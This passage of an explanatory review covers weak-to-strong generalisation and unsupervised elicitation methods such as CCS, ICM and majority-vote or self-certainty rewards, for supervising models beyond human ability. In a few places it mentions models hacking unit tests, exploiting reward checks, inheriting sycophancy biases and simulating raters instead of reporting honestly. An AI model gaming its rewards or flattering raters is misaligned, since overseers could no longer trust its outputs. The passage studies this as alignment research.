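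Charikar and colleagues tested the bound on artificial data and on three datasets of molecular properties, where the student was a linear layer on top of a network pretrained on molecules. In their plots, the gain was roughly equal to the misfit. In the detailed figures for one dataset, however, all eight students did worse than the simple bound allows. With the best supervisor, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was 0.90, but the student's error was 1.07. The true function was probably not quite in V, and the student saw a limited number of examples. A second version of the theorem allows for both by adding error terms.

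Measuring the misfit requires no golden labels, because it only compares the student's answers with the supervisor's. In the example above, we could conclude that the student had improved by at least 0.08 without knowing that the supervisor's error was 0.30. But this conclusion depends on the truth being in V, which unlabelled data can't establish. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse, the misfit matched how much less accurate the student was than its supervisor.

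Li and Cai construct a case where the same data are consistent with the student doing better or worse than its supervisor. The supervisor's answers contain a term that the student can't represent, and the misfit is 1. If the truth contains the same term, leaving it out raises the squared error from the supervisor's 3.25 to the student's 4.25. If the truth contains the opposite term, leaving it out lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. The questions and both models' answers are identical in the two cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them.

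The other assumptions are easier to relax. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to cross-entropy, and so to classification. They also allow non-convex sets if the student is a blend of several models. This adds an error that shrinks as the number of models grows. Neither extension explains why a fully fine-tuned network, which could fit almost any labels, would leave any misfit. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that other theories restrain the student by penalising its complexity more heavily or by stopping its training early.

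### Correction by similar examples

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) argues that a student can correct some of its supervisor's mistakes by treating similar texts alike. Suppose a supervisor mislabels a film review but would label most paraphrases of it correctly. A student that treats similar texts alike can copy the mistake only by getting the paraphrases wrong too, which makes it fit the labels worse overall. Training the student to fit the labels therefore favours the correct answer on the original review.

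The theorem needs two properties. The student has to be robust, meaning that it gives an example the same answer as its neighbours. The data also have to "expand", meaning that correctly labelled examples have plenty of mislabelled neighbours. A number c measures this. If c is 0.8, then any half of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among more than 40 per cent of the mislabelled ones. For examples that share the same true label,

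student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αR / (1 − 2α),

where α is the supervisor's error rate, D is how often the student disagrees with the supervisor, and R is the share of examples on which the student isn't robust. With α at 0.2, D at 0.15, c at 0.8 and a fully robust student, the error is at most 0.11. Without the expansion property, one could say only that it is at most D + α, or 0.35. Disagreement raises this bound, whereas it lowers the misfit bound, because Lang and colleagues don't assume that the student could represent the truth exactly. Its departures from the supervisor may therefore be mistakes of its own.

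Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a crude supervisor, a rule that called a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counts words could reproduce this rule exactly by giving weight only to those two words. They instead trained a linear classifier on the output of a pretrained network that places sentences with similar meanings close together. Among negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11 per cent of the time and the student at most 4 per cent, over five training runs. Among positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33 per cent of the time and the student up to 35 per cent. The measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, and the bound predicted a correction only for the negative ones. The student also did much better than guessing on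 reviews the rule had left unlabelled.

This is a good result for the theory, but it comes from one simple task. Measuring expansion also required the true labels, so a supervisor without them could not use it to predict whether the student would correct the errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on the theorem and traces the correction to examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can use, and a harder one, which only the student can use. For example, a review might call a film horrible and also complain that the plot makes no sense. The student learns from it that complaints about the plot are negative, and can then judge reviews that contain no word like "horrible".

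### What pretraining contributes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes how a student that is right 60 per cent of the time can reach 75 per cent after training on the labels of a supervisor that is right 70 per cent of the time. It attributes the gain to the student and supervisor having learned different things. The student gained most of its knowledge in pretraining, and two theories from 2026 try to describe how that knowledge helps.

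*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the task to finding a direction. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the true answer depends only on how far the input points in one hidden direction. The supervisor uses a direction that is somewhat off. The student starts with its own direction and adjusts it slightly after each labelled example. When d is a million, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to the hidden one, with a correlation of about 0.001. The paper considers functions with no overall linear or quadratic trend. For these functions, the training signal from a random start is too weak to follow, and the student fails even with correct labels when the number of examples grows only in proportion to d.

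Yao and colleagues model pretraining as spectral initialisation, starting the student in the direction along which unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the hidden true direction, training moves the student towards the true one despite the supervisor's bias. The theorem guarantees that the student's error falls to a level that rises with the square of that bias, but not that more weak labels will reduce it further. In simulations, very long training slowly brought the student's performance back towards its supervisor's.

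For the three functions analysed, the proof establishes this region only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the hidden direction, although in simulations the region reached about 50 degrees. The theorem also limits the student's distance from the truth but doesn't compare it directly with the supervisor's, so whether the student ends up closer to the truth depends on how far off the particular supervisor is.

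Yao and colleagues tested the idea on language models, using copies saved at intervals during pretraining as students, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. A one-billion-parameter model from the same family supervised each copy on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. Roughly the first 15 Pythia copies failed to beat their supervisor. Later copies did progressively better until the results levelled off and fluctuated, a pattern the researchers call a phase transition. They also found that the gains correlated with how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from the network, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data.

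The experiment shows that a barely pretrained student can't outperform a competent supervisor. This is expected, because such a student would probably do badly even with golden labels. The correlation with the probes is also less informative than it looks, because the student was itself a linear classifier on the frozen network and so was unlikely to do well where a linear probe did badly.

Pretraining is not mathematically required either. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks with random internal features, where the student is simply wider than its teacher. For some targets and stopping times, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. Yao and colleagues accept that gains without pretraining are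 possible under specific assumptions, and present their argument as one about language models.

In the other theory, fine-tuning elicits features that the student already has. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a small s-dimensional subspace of the full d-dimensional space, but hasn't found the direction itself. The weak model has learned the direction for one task. Training on its labels turns the student's features for that task towards the right direction, and the number of examples needed grows as s^(3/2), regardless of d. If s is 100 and d is 10,000, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If pretraining hadn't found the subspace, even the best possible method would need on the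 order of 10,000.

The theorem also shows that the student keeps its features for other tasks, whereas standard fine-tuning in the same theoretical setting can overwrite those that resemble the target. It does not show that the student becomes more accurate than the weak model on the target task, because the weak model's error limits the guaranteed accuracy. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) comes closer to showing this, using a simpler theoretical model. It proves that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and draw on pretraining for the hard ones that the teacher can't represent.

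These models are all much simpler than a real language model. Yao and colleagues reduce pretraining to finding one direction in Gaussian data. The elicitation theory uses a two-layer network whose neurons pretraining has already grouped by task, and nearly all of the network's training inputs lie in the right subspace. Moniri and Hassani assume the student already knows the hard feature exactly. The theories make it plausible that weak labels can draw out knowledge they don't contain, but they don't predict how much a particular language model will improve.

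### What the theories predict for human supervisors

A student trained on human ratings should avoid copying most of the raters' careless mistakes but still learn most of the blind spots they share. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. This fits the prediction but doesn't prove that the biases came from the raters.

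The student can probably represent an error that human raters share, so the error adds little to the misfit term in the bound and the student inherits it. Neighbouring examples can't correct the error either if they carry the same wrong label. If raters miss crashes on empty files, the student could correct those labels only if its network placed the affected programs close to programs whose crashes raters do notice. The labels on the rejected programs might then outweigh those on the approved ones. The way a model groups flaws may therefore matter as much as its raters' accuracy.

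Shared errors often come from spurious correlations, in which a feature usually accompanies the right answer without determining it. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. Cows in deserts and camels in pastures form the minority group. In their model, a student with enough weak labels always outperforms its supervisor if the minority group makes up the same share of both models' training data. The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the two shares. If the minority group makes up 40 per cent of the supervisor's training data and 10 per cent of the student's, the student can do worse than its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels.

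Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with pretrained vision models on four image datasets. Adding minority examples to the student's data helped when the supervisor had learned from balanced data. When the supervisor had learned from skewed data, the student gained most from equally skewed data and less as the data became more balanced, probably because such a supervisor labels minority examples badly and balanced data contain more of them. A student could likewise gain less from human reviewers who learned on ordinary programs if the model's programs were more often unusual.

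Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss less sensitive to wrong labels, raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. With a skewed supervisor and balanced data, however, part of the benefit came from discarding minority examples. This is a drawback for oversight, where the unusual cases may be the dangerous ones.

Collecting more human labels would not solve the problem. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, a student trained on biased labels does not converge on the true function. Adding raters doesn't reveal a shared error either, because, as Li and Cai prove, comparing supervisors shows only how their errors differ. A few golden labels would help a great deal, but they have to come from someone who can judge the task correctly. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 750 golden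 labels were enough to tell, with 90 per cent reliability, which of up to 256 weak supervisors a student would improve on.

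## How can a model be trained with no labels at all?

A student can inherit any error that its supervisors share, and one way to prevent this is to train it without supervisors. Unsupervised elicitation instead uses coherence to separate good answers from bad ones. A model's judgements should not contradict one another, and if they all apply the same concept, most of them should be predictable from the rest. These two tests rule out random judgements, but a consistently wrong set can still pass, so the methods depend on what the model has already learned.

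### Reading the answer from the activations

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for answers inside a network instead of in its output. Collin Burns was later the first author of the weak-to-strong study.

CCS writes out a yes-no question, such as whether a program works, twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". One text in this contrast pair is true and the other false, but CCS has no label showing which. It runs the network on both texts and records the internal activations at the last word of each.

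The most obvious difference between the two texts is that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no". To remove it, CCS takes the average activation of all the "yes" texts and subtracts it from each of them, then does the same for the "no" texts. After this normalisation, the endings alone no longer form two separate clusters. A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "no" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

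L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, because exactly one of the two texts is true. A probe could satisfy this term by assigning 0.5 to every text, so the second term, the confidence loss, is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. With 0.5 and 0.5 the total loss is 0.25, and with 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.01. The confidence loss would not work alone, because a probe could satisfy it by assigning both texts a probability of zero.

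Swapping the probabilities, so that the "yes" text gets 0.1 and the "no" text 0.9, gives the same loss. The probe therefore sorts texts into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues calculated the accuracy with each group taken as the true one and reported the higher figure, which requires golden labels. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the true group without labels. For example, if half of a set of statements are true, both statements in a random pair are true only about a quarter of the time, so the correct choice is the one that makes most "A and B" statements false.

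On ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, averaged over five models. The models' direct answers, adjusted so that half of them were "yes", were right 67.2 per cent of the time. A probe trained on golden labels was right 83.7 per cent of the time. A CCS probe trained on one dataset often worked about as well on another, even when the tasks were different, which suggests that it had found something more general than a quirk of one dataset.

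Burns, Ye and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. Correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had much the same effect, so the unusual prompt itself may have caused the drop. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the model encoded correct answers it did not give.

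CCS works only if the network has a direction that separates true from false, which requires the model to be actively evaluating whether the text is true. Even then, the probe may find something else, because the most salient feature left after normalisation is not necessarily knowledge, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out.

### Labels that predict one another

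CCS trains a probe without changing the model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues instead generate labels for fine-tuning the whole model. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that has no contradictions and in which the base model can predict each label from the others.

To measure mutual predictability, ICM hides one label and puts all the other labelled examples into the model's prompt. It then reads off the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

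P = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples),

where xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label. P is at most zero, and it is close to zero when the model can confidently infer each label from the rest. If the labels all follow a concept the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness, the examples in the prompt point to that concept and the hidden label follows from it. A jumble of right and wrong labels gives the model much less to go on.

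People supply simple rules for what counts as a contradiction. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct, and reply A can't be better than reply B if B is better than A. ICM checks every example against every other in both directions, so its count I includes each contradiction twice. The overall score of a set of labels is

U = αP − I,

where α sets how much predictability matters relative to contradictions.

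Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The correct labels are false, true, false, true. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.90 (an invented figure) when it sees the other three. P is then 4 × log 0.90, or about −0.42. The labels don't contradict each other, so with α at 50 the score is about −21.

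Reversing all four labels creates no contradictions either. But the model has learned from its training text what "harmless" means, so it would assign the reversed labels lower probabilities. If each were 0.60, the score would be about −102. ICM can therefore distinguish true labels from false ones where CCS can't, provided the model has already learned the right meanings of the words in the task description.

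Now suppose that all four labels are "true". A model that has just seen three claims labelled "true" may well give a high probability to a fourth, so let each label have a probability of 0.95. P is about −0.21, and αP about −10. Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do claims 3 and 4, and counting each contradiction twice makes I equal to 4. The score is about −14, which is higher than the −21 for the correct labels. With these probabilities, the correct labels score higher only if α is below about 18.5, and Wen and colleagues used values from 20 to 50. They also found in practice that maximising U left many contradictions, so ICM repairs them directly.

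### The search

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, because even 1,000 yes-no labels allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. ICM builds up a good set step by step:

1. Give random labels to eight random examples and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the existing labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination of labels for the two examples and choose the one with the highest U.
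4. Compare U with its value before step 2, decide whether to keep the changes, and return to step 2.

With no starting labels, the model would have no examples of the task, and its first labels would be close to guesses. Starting with random labels for the whole dataset, or with the model's own direct answers, often left the search stuck in a bad solution. Eight examples are enough to show the model what kind of task it is without adding many errors. Step 2 can also return to examples that already have labels, so the search can correct early mistakes.

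The repair in step 3 takes effect only if it raises U. It would probably not correct the four claims once all of them were labelled "true", because changing one pair would break the pattern that made the labels so predictable. It probably helps by acting on each new label as it arrives, before the model has been given enough "true" labels to predict another. Repairing before scoring also makes the search more likely to keep correct new labels. Without the repair, a correct label that contradicted several wrong ones would lower U, and the search would tend to reject it.

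Step 4 follows simulated annealing, a search technique that accepts some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck. ICM always keeps a change that raises U. If the change in U, written Δ, is negative, ICM keeps it with probability

e^(Δ/T), where T = 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n)

and n is the number of the current step. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of staying at the first step but only about a 2 per cent chance at the thousandth.

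Every new label adds a negative number to P. With α at 50, a label with a probability of 0.90 lowers the score by about 5 points unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. A large α therefore tends to give better labels, but it can make the search reject nearly every new label. Wen and colleagues always started at 50 and sometimes lowered α to 20 or 30 when progress was slow, without checking the results against golden labels. The search took two to four steps per example on average.

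### What ICM achieved

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label a few thousand training examples for each task, fine-tuned the base model on them and tested it on new questions. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models separately on golden labels (crowd workers' labels for Alpaca) and on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial assistant. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Golden or crowd labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels | CCS probe |
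|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Factual claims (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 (golden) | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca) | 65.5 (crowd) | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post a man wrote | 80.5 (golden) | 77.0 | 79.7 | not tested |

On maths and factual claims, ICM came within about a point of the golden labels. The CCS figures overstate how well that method does without labels, because the team used golden labels to choose the best layer of the network and the better of the two readings. ICM's performance also depended on the model's ability. On TruthfulQA, an eight-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse with ICM than with golden labels, while the 70-billion-parameter model in the table did about equally well with either.

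On Alpaca, each training label was one person's opinion, but the test labels were the majority view of four people. ICM was thus better than single opinions at teaching the model what a group prefers. That is useful, but the standard was still human judgement. The blog-post task gives the clearest result for the case where the model knows more than its supervisors. The answer there was a fact, and the human annotators had done much worse than the model. Prompting the model with their labels failed to bring out its full ability.

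The researchers write that they were initially very sceptical because the results looked too good. They repeated the experiments on copies of the data with the labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings on another model with separately written code.

To test whether any labels of similar accuracy would have done as well, they also trained models on golden labels, with enough flipped at random to match the accuracy of ICM's. In every comparison the models did better with ICM's labels. In the weak-to-strong experiments, by contrast, students ignored random errors and copied systematic ones. Those systematic errors came from a different model and drew the student away from what it knew. ICM's errors come from the student itself, so they probably fit its existing understanding of the task and do less to obscure what the task is.

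When all eight starting labels were wrong, the eight-billion-parameter model lost some accuracy on TruthfulQA but did not fail, since the search could revise those labels later. Removing the contradiction rules made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, because the search rarely gave every example the same label there, whereas on Alpaca it almost always did. Wen and colleagues conclude that most of the performance comes from mutual predictability and that the rules mainly prevent trivial solutions. Later work found that simpler methods nearly match ICM.

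### An assistant without human ratings

In the largest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet. Conversations from commercial training data are too long to fit thousands of them in one prompt, so the team changed the algorithm. The revised version starts with the model's own labels for all the examples and splits the data into several parts. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on all parts but one, then uses that copy to relabel the remaining part. Within each group of related examples, it keeps the most confident label and changes any that contradict it. It does this for each part, then repeats the whole procedure.

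The team labelled 5,000 pairs of replies in this way, with only a one-sentence description of the task: reply A is more helpful, harmless and honest than reply B. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant from commercial-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. It also learned faster, about two and a half times as fast on chat.

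The scores came from the reward model behind Claude 4 Opus, so they measure how highly another model rated the answers. In a direct test of the reward models, with 5,000 training examples each, the human-supervised one based on Claude 4 Sonnet was more accurate on average than ICM's. On two hard sets of comparisons, the human-supervised model was right 66 per cent of the time, while most of the others were close to chance. ICM's reward model beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6 per cent. When the reward models were based on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's was slightly better than one trained on 5,000 human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues of the first version of the work, describes an earlier assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which a commercial preference model preferred to its human-supervised counterpart.

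People still have to describe the task and decide what the assistant should aim for. ICM also can't discover a preference that isn't salient to the model, such as a fondness for poems about the sun. Wen and colleagues suggest combining ICM with a constitution, a written list of principles for the assistant. ICM would judge which replies follow each principle, and people, perhaps with help from AI, would check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

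### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

ICM chooses among a few possible labels, which suits yes-no questions and comparisons. To train a model directly on longer answers, researchers have instead used reinforcement learning with rewards based on the model's own output.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gets its labels by majority vote. The model writes 64 solutions to a maths problem, and the most common final answer serves as the label. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it reaches that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The model trains this way on a test's own questions, without their answers, before it takes the test.

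This method raised the score of the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. Its average over three maths tests and one in graduate-level science rose from 31.1 to 54.9, although the science score fell slightly. Trained models also did better than a majority vote of the original model, even though such votes were their only training signal at the start. This is possible because the labels improve along with the model, and because even a wrong label produces many correct rewards. Suppose 20 of the 64 solutions give the same wrong answer, which becomes the label, while 10 give the right answer and 34 give various other wrong answers. Those 34 still correctly receive no reward.

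Confidence is another possible reward. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty. At each step of writing, a model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

−(1/V) Σ log(V · pⱼ),

averaged over all steps, where V is the size of the vocabulary and pⱼ the probability of token j. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give 0. One token at 0.7 and three at 0.1 give 0.43, and one at 0.97 and three at 0.01 give 2.08. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and training favours those with above-average self-certainty. The method never looks at the final answer.

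After training on 7,500 maths problems with self-certainty as the reward, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 61.2 per cent of test problems, up from 54.4. Training with golden answers or a majority-vote reward raised the score to 63.6. The model trained on self-certainty also improved from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent on a programming test, while the one trained on golden answers in maths did not improve. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole solution instead of its last line. Some of the gains in their study may come from learning to write coherent answers, as a smaller model did after initially writing repetitive text and solving none of the programming problems.

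Many of these results are hard to interpret because they come from Qwen models. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning greatly improved Qwen models' maths scores even with random or deliberately wrong rewards. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the reward contained information about correctness.

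### Why the gains stop

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards of this kind make a model more certain of what it already tends to answer. Take the idealised account of training that Shapira and colleagues used, and suppose each round gives the rewarded answer a weight of 2 and all others a weight of 1. The model initially gives one wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and the right answer 35 per cent. The wrong answer wins the vote and gets the reward. Its share rises to 57 per cent after one round, 73 per cent after two and 84 per cent after three, while the right answer's share falls to about 9 per cent. He and colleagues prove that the initial majority answer's share approaches 100 per cent as long as the majority stays the same and each round has some effect. They call this sharpening, and it helps when the majority is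 right but does harm when it is wrong.

Taking more samples doesn't help with a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways in which a vote can fail. The sample may be unrepresentative of the model's usual answers, or the model's most common answer may itself be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that one attempt is correct. The chance that a vote over m attempts differs from the model's most common answer is at most

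e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

If ρ is 0.4, a vote over 65 attempts is wrong at least 73 per cent of the time, and a vote over 641 attempts is almost certain to be wrong. Adding attempts makes the vote settle more consistently on a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues add that nobody can generally detect a wrong majority without outside supervision, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one. Their method only reduces the effect of unrepresentative samples.

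He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, the majority-vote reward worked as well as a reward based on known correct answers, or slightly better. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The team varied four training settings for each of five rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. How training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the overall probability of a solution led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers the product of the probabilities. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

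*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) likewise reports that a model's self-certainty can rise while its reasoning gets less accurate. In one example, the model checked its work repeatedly and became more certain, but still gave a wrong answer.

One could stop training before the decline, but choosing the best moment requires golden labels, as it did in the weak-to-strong experiments. When Gkountouras et al. trained a model with majority voting on a pool of 339 problems, its score on AIME 2024 peaked at 41.4 per cent and then fell to 39.4. He et al. propose using the step at which training collapses to measure how suitable a model is for reinforcement learning, and say that this needs no golden labels. However, they define collapse by how often the self-generated reward matches the true one, and measuring that requires golden labels.

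Training on 32 or 128 problems avoided the decline, but training on 512 or more did not. He et al. think that a few problems change the model only locally, whereas many change its general behaviour. In another experiment, they chose 32 problems on which nearly all of the model's majority votes were wrong. The model became certain of these wrong answers, yet its scores on other maths tests improved. The reward can't have taught it the correct answers to those problems, but it may have made the model give its most likely answer more consistently on other questions, where that answer was right.

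### Which models benefit

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Majority voting gave lasting gains only for a Qwen model with extra pretraining in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved in science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as it converged on a single output, which maximised agreement. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried.

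Part of Rahman and colleagues' explanation is how quickly the reward saturates, meaning that it comes within one per cent of its maximum. Slower saturation went with larger gains even when the models were trained with correct answers. On just eight maths problems, the specialised Qwen model took 302 steps to saturate and gained about 30 points on a standard maths test, while a Llama model saturated after 55 steps and gained about 11. The Llama model's solutions were more varied, so a lack of variety does not explain the difference. But its correct answers often lacked what the team calls reasoning faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning supports the answer. This suggests that the model had memorised them.

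They then tried to give a Llama model this property in advance. They fine-tuned it on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning, after which majority voting produced real gains. The gains were larger when they first continued the model's pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. The experiment supports their explanation, but the worked solutions all had correct final answers, so the final stage worked without labels only because an earlier stage had used many.

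Gkountouras and colleagues use the same votes for on-policy distillation, with better results. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that is shown one solution reaching the majority answer, while the student doesn't see that solution. On 83 competition problems, this raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 66.0 to 76.5 per cent, compared with 70.3 for Zuo and colleagues' method. Giving the teacher a solution known to be correct raised the score only slightly further, to 76.9. Showing it only the majority answer gave 69.5, so most of the benefit came from the reasoning in the solution. The method trains for only one pass through the data, which leaves less time for a collapse.

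After training, the model also solved some problems that it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts. Gkountouras and colleagues take this as evidence of more than sharpening, though the tests are small. The effect on individual questions still varied with whether the most common answer was right and how many attempts agreed on it. Across 1,493 results from three models, accuracy rose by 21.5 points where the most common answer was right but weak, meaning that less than half of the attempts gave it, and by 4.3 where it was right and confident. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points where that answer was wrong and weak, and fell by 3.0 where it was wrong and confident. Only 41 results were in this last group, which is reassuring for competition problems, but the proportion could be much higher on tasks where the model has learned a common human mistake.

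He and colleagues see more promise in rewards that don't come from the model's confidence. In one experiment, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and then check its own result, which is much easier than finding a solution. The reward briefly became less accurate as the model learned to exploit the checks, but then recovered. A model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent. This approach needs tasks where checking is easy, such as arithmetic and formal proofs.

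## How do these methods relate to each other and to other proposals?

Without labels, a model can learn what its developers want only from the task description and from pretraining. Other approaches add human labels, and differ in which cases people label and how much help they get.

| Approach | Labels used | Main assumption | Typical failure | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Flawed labels on all cases | The truth is easier to learn than the errors | The student copies errors that the labellers share | Label everything as well as they can |
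| Easy-to-hard generalisation | Reliable labels on easy cases | What works on easy cases carries over to hard ones | The model learns a rule that holds only for easy cases | Label easy cases, and know which cases are easy |
| Unsupervised elicitation | None from outside | The intended concept is salient to the model | The labels follow a different concept | Describe the task and check the result |
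| Scalable oversight | Labels from people with AI help | Judging with help is easier than doing the task | A persuasive wrong argument misleads the judge | Judge the cases, with assistance |

For the bank software, raters in the weak-to-strong approach would approve or reject every program, including those too long to review properly. In the easy-to-hard approach, they would label only programs short enough to test thoroughly. With scalable oversight, they would review the long programs using a list of suspected bugs. With unsupervised elicitation, they would write a sentence about what makes a program good and let the model do the labelling.

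### Ignoring the weak labels

Wen and colleagues write that unsupervised elicitation can be thought of as a special case of weak-to-strong generalisation that ignores the weak labels. The confidence loss makes this precise, because its weight α sets how much the student's own rounded prediction counts relative to the supervisor's label. If the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1, the training target at α = 0 is 0.3, which is pure imitation. The target rises to 0.475 at α = 0.25 and 0.65 at α = 0.5. At α = 1, it is 1 regardless of the supervisor's label, which is pure self-training.

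When α is above 0.5, the target always falls on the student's side of 0.5, however sure the supervisor is. For example, if α is 0.75 and the student leans towards "yes", the target is at least 0.75, even if the supervisor is certain that the answer is "no". The supervisor's label can still make the student less confident about that question, but it can't reverse the student's answer by itself.

In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, α passed 0.5 for the largest students after about 13 per cent of training. The labels probably had most of their influence before then, and afterwards these students were closer to the unsupervised end than the name "weak-to-strong" suggests. EleutherAI set α at 0.5, the midpoint. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the confidence losses in weak-to-strong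 work resemble unsupervised techniques such as CCS.

Setting α to 1 from the start would not reproduce ICM, though. The student would only become more confident in its initial answers, and a base model's direct answers are often no better than guesses. ICM searches for labels, choosing each one based on the others, so the labels can improve before any fine-tuning begins. The gain comes from this search, even if one counts the eight random labels it starts with as a weak supervisor that is right half the time. Wen and colleagues' claim is therefore right about where the labels come from, but it leaves out the search.

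Developers also lose information when they discard labels, because even poor labels can identify the intended concept. Wen and colleagues had a model write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as the better one. When they ran ICM on a base model with 70 billion parameters and asked it only which poem was better, the method did no better than chance. If a careless labeller who preferred poems that mention the sun had labelled 1,000 pairs and got 60 per cent of them right, about 600 labels would agree with the rule "prefer the sun", against about 500 for any unrelated idea of quality. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance.

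In unsupervised elicitation, the prompt is the only source outside the model that specifies what to elicit. Canavan and colleagues found that most methods follow the most salient feature even when the prompt specifies a different one.

Weak labels favour a model that simulates human raters over one that reports honestly, because only the simulator reproduces the raters' mistakes. Dropping the labels removes this incentive. Human opinion may still be more salient to the model than the truth, but the model hasn't been trained to prefer it.

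### Learning from easy cases

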